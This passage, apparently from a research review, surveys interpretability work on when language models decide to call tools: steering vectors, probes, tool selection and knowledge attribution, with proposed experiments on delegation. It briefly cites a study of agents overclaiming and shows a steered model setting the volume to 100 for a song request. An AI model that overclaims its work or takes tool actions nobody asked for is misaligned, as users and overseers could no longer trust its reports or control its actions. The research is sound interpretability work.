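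The vector also worked for web search, database queries and email, none of which were used to find it. The researchers tested 100 pairs of prompts for each tool, keeping the vector's direction but adjusting its length to the new task. Adding the vector always produced a tool call and subtracting it always prevented one, while a random vector changed no decisions. The prompts still contrasted a request to act with a request to discuss, so the results are stronger evidence that the vector transfers between tools than that it transfers between kinds of request.

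To test different wording, the researchers used requests without an instruction, such as "I haven't gotten to … yet". Subtracting the vector stopped 93.1% of the calls that Qwen3-8B would have made. At 1.5 times the strength, it stopped all of them, while a random vector stopped 16.2%. The contrast is weaker in Qwen3.5-9B, one of the six other models, where the random vector stopped 73.8%.

### Weaker control in long agent runs

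The researchers also applied the same vector to recorded runs from τ²-Bench, which tests a model as a customer service agent. These contexts were closer to what real agents face, with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the vector prevented 36.7% of Qwen3-8B's tool calls, and adding it produced calls in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. Random vectors changed 1.5% and 0% of these decisions, respectively.

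So the vector still affects the decision, but the model no longer depends on it in the way the short prompts suggested. The effects of subtracting and adding the vector also vary a good deal between models. With a vector fitted to each model, subtraction prevented 97.0% of calls in Qwen3-14B. In Qwen3.5-4B, subtraction prevented 88.4% of calls, but addition produced calls in only 7.5% of text turns. In Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, subtraction prevented 75.0% of calls, and addition produced calls in 92.0% of text turns.

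### A default to call, and what suppresses it

The difference between prompts with action verbs and prompts with analysis verbs could arise because action verbs add a signal for calling the tool, or because analysis verbs suppress an existing tendency to call it. To distinguish these explanations, Gong and colleagues used neutral verbs such as "handle" and "consider", and removed parts of the surrounding instructions. These instructions assign the model a role, describe the available tools and give a template for tool calls.

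| Instructions in the prompt | Probability of a call, neutral verb | Probability of a call, analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool descriptions and format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role and tool descriptions | Under 0.000001 | Under 0.000001 |
| Role and format template | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

With the full instructions, a neutral verb usually leads to a call, so calling is the default and analysis verbs suppress it. Empty turns and unrelated questions led to no calls, so the default does not apply to every message.

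Transcoders, the sparse replacements for network layers described earlier, gave similar results. The vector forms mainly in layers 20 to 23, where features more active for analysis verbs contributed about twice as much to the difference as features more active for action verbs. Switching off the effects of five suppressing features, out of 655,360, raised the rate of calls on prompts with analysis verbs from 0% to 25.5%. In all seven models, the analysis-verb features contributed more than the action-verb features, 1.3 to 3.3 times as much.

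Adding the vector at layer 24 also restored the support that three later attention heads give to the call token. For action verbs, these heads attend more to the format template and less to the role instructions. A feature in layer 34 that responds to the boundaries of tool descriptions contributes to the call token as well. Restoring only that feature produced calls on 37.0% of the prompts with analysis verbs, compared with 6.5% for a control feature. Gong and colleagues don't claim to have found a complete circuit, and they haven't resolved how the network computes the vector from the instructions and request.

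The last row of the table raises a doubt about whether the vector represents delegation. When the prompt contains only the format template, it describes no tool that could do the work, yet the model opens a tool call almost every time. The main experiment has a similar problem because its tool only saves a file. The model still has to write the function itself and include the code in the call, so it is choosing whether to act on the code or talk about it, rather than whether to delegate the work. Web search is closer to delegation, and the vector's success there shows that both cases share a signal for starting a call, but that signal may be all the vector represents.

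### Deciding before any written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing may already lean towards a tool call before it starts reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, to predict whether it would eventually call a tool. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, and the AUROC was above 0.90 in all four model-benchmark combinations and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC dropped when the model was about 5% of the way through its reasoning, but was close to 1 by the end. The probes' predictions at the start and end matched in more than 80% of cases.

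This is good evidence that the prompt makes a call more or less likely from the start, but not that the choice is already fixed. When a model samples its tokens at random, the same prompt can lead to a call in one run and a direct answer in the next. The activations before the first new token are identical in both runs, so no probe on them could predict which will happen. A probe can detect only how strongly the prompt favours a call, and this is sometimes obvious from the text because none of the available tools fits the request. A classifier given only the prompt text would show how much of the probe's score comes from such cases.

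Steering gives some causal support. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a vector from the difference between the average early activations for calls and non-calls. At the highest strengths, adding or subtracting this vector reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions when the models reasoned in writing. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it cannot play music, but when it is steered, its reasoning leads it to set the volume to 100. However, the researchers applied the vector throughout the prompt and the reply, so a reversal could come from the vector's effect on the reasoning and not from the early state alone.

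### Which tool to call

A tool call also requires a choice of tool. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt over two or three example requests for each of 15 tools. To steer from one tool to another, they added the difference between the two tools' averages. In eight models with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, this changed the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of the 210 possible switches. Random vectors of the same length succeeded at most three times.

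Many of the remaining failures occur because four of the tools' names start with "get". The edit at the last layer affects only the next token, so it cannot turn a request for the weather into one for the news. This limits the method to 165 of the 210 switches, and it succeeded on 161 to 163 of those in the three best models.

The edit might work only by raising the score of the target tool's name. That seems to be true at the last layer, where writing the first token of the name worked at least as well. To test other layers, Wu and colleagues removed the part of each steering vector that directly raises the scores of the tool names. In the three models they examined most closely, 92% to 100% of the successful switches remained in the middle layers, but almost none remained at the last layer. The middle layers therefore contain something that helps determine the choice of tool before the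 model prepares to write the tool's name.

The activations may reflect the topic of the request rather than the model's choice of tool. A separate network that read only the request could identify the right tool about as well as the language model's activations could. To separate topic from choice, the researchers shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed a model's choice without changing the request. Gemma 3 4B's last-layer activations matched the choice made under the same order 172 times and the choice made under the other order 75 times. Qwen 3 4B's activations matched each choice 76 times. None of the three models passed the test at the middle layers, where steering had its clearest advantage.

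In these experiments, the researchers also wrote the opening of the tool call into the reply. The vectors therefore show which tool the model will name once the researchers have decided that it will call one.

### Where an answer came from

After a tool returns its result, a model may use that result or rely on its own memory. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell the two apart. They took Wikipedia passages and tested whether a model could recall a name from each one without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name, so the model had to complete a sentence from memory. If it could not, they left the name in, so the model had to read it from the passage. Each example therefore had only one possible source for the name, and the two sources never contradicted each other.

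In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, linear probes that combined several layers reached F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.92 on the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 on the last token of the name. Classifiers given only the passage scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the passage's wording explains part of the probes' performance but not most of it.

Such a classifier could miss another difference between the passages. When the model reads the answer, the name has already appeared in the prompt, so a probe could be detecting the repetition. Brink and colleagues tested this by placing the right answer in an unrelated passage. The linear probe's score fell to 0.72 and a non-linear probe's to 0.54, which is close to chance. Repetition therefore explains some of the linear probe's success and nearly all of the non-linear probe's.

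Two further tests show that the probe was not just detecting whether a passage was present or whether the model knew the fact. When the researchers paired facts the model knew with irrelevant passages, the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory. When both memory and the passage could supply the answer, it attributed 87.1% to the passage. This second figure doesn't measure the probe's accuracy, because there is no independent record of which source the model used.

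Brink and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, but *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) provides some causal evidence. When a model was answering from memory, increasing its attention to the answer in the passage could make it give that answer instead. The attention head that the researchers used to trace answers back to the passage often attended to the right words even when the model answered from memory, so this attention alone does not show that the model used the passage.

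Distinguishing prompt from memory is too coarse a test for delegation, because a search result, a remark by the user and the model's own earlier calculation are all part of the prompt. In the earlier example of the train to Leeds, a probe of this kind might show that the model read the departure time instead of recalling it, but not whether the time came from a tool. To test whether a model remembers that a tool supplied a fact, researchers could put the same sentence in a tool result or a user message and have the model restate it. They would then have to show that the activations on the restated words still differ by source, and that swapping the part that differs changes the model's answer about where the fact came from.

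### Another agent, or another person's wishes

Some agents hand work to other agents without being told to. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of 100 document reviews where the prompt neither required nor forbade them, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Training can also make a model delegate more often. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), a model delegated in 1 of 110 runs before training on examples of agents working together, and in 87 of 110 after two rounds of that training. These counts of behavior don't show whether the models represent delegation in their activations.

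As of December 2026, no probing or patching study on arXiv appears to separate delegation to another agent from the format of the output. The two are hard to separate in deployed systems. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a main agent delegates a subtask through a tool call. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) describes the same arrangement in OpenAI's Codex CLI, where one tool starts a subagent and others send it input, wait for it or close it. A probe trained on such runs could reach high accuracy by detecting the tool's name. The vector that Gong and colleagues found would probably affect decisions to delegate too, but it would do so whether the tool was another agent or a calculator.

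Even less research has directly examined whether models represent acting on someone else's behalf. The closest study, by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, looks at conflicting instructions, but a signal for which instruction the model will follow doesn't necessarily represent whom the model is working for.

### A test that fixes the output format

The behavioural study *Act or Escalate?* (2026) comes close to a suitable format. A model makes a prediction, then ends its next reply with 0 to act on it or 1 to pass the case on. Both decisions have the same format, which removes the tool-call token problem. But 1 always means passing the case on, so a direction that makes the model write 1 would look like a direction for delegation.

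A test could avoid this by changing what the symbols mean from prompt to prompt. Suppose each prompt describes a task and two workers, K and M. One is the model and the other is another agent. The developer assigns the task at random, and the model confirms the assignment in one line.

| K is | M is | The model writes | Who performs the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Another agent | "Assigned: K" | The model |
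| The model | Another agent | "Assigned: M" | Another agent |
| Another agent | The model | "Assigned: K" | Another agent |
| Another agent | The model | "Assigned: M" | The model |

Every output is equally common for both performers. The performer is determined by an exclusive or of the letter and the list of workers, so if a linear probe identified the performer on new tasks and new letters, the network would have combined the letter and the list itself.

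To test whether the network uses the result, researchers could swap the relevant coordinates between the first and third rows, where the model writes the same words, then ask whether the model should start work now or wait. The model would again answer with one symbol whose meaning varies. If it was about to start, it should now wait, and if it was about to wait, it should now start. It should still be able to name the assigned letter and describe the task. As a further control, researchers could make both workers other agents. Swapping them should then not make the model start or stop.

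In the next stage, the model would choose whether to do each task itself or delegate it to the other agent. Many of the tasks would have to be ones the model solves about half the time, so that it sometimes keeps and sometimes delegates tasks of equal difficulty. Otherwise, a direction that seems to represent delegation might only represent the need for help. Replacing the other agent with a calculator would show whether the same direction also represents delegating to a tool.

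A similar design would work for acting on another's behalf. The model would perform the same task in every run, and the researchers would vary only which of two users with different preferences had asked for it. They could then swap the coordinates that differ between runs and see whether a later choice follows the other user's preferences.

Researchers could first try this test with the existing tool-call vector, since the test doesn't require the model to output a tool-call token. If the vector represents handing over work, adding it should make the model choose the other worker, whichever letter labels that worker. If it only prepares the model to open a tool call, the model's choices should stay about the same.
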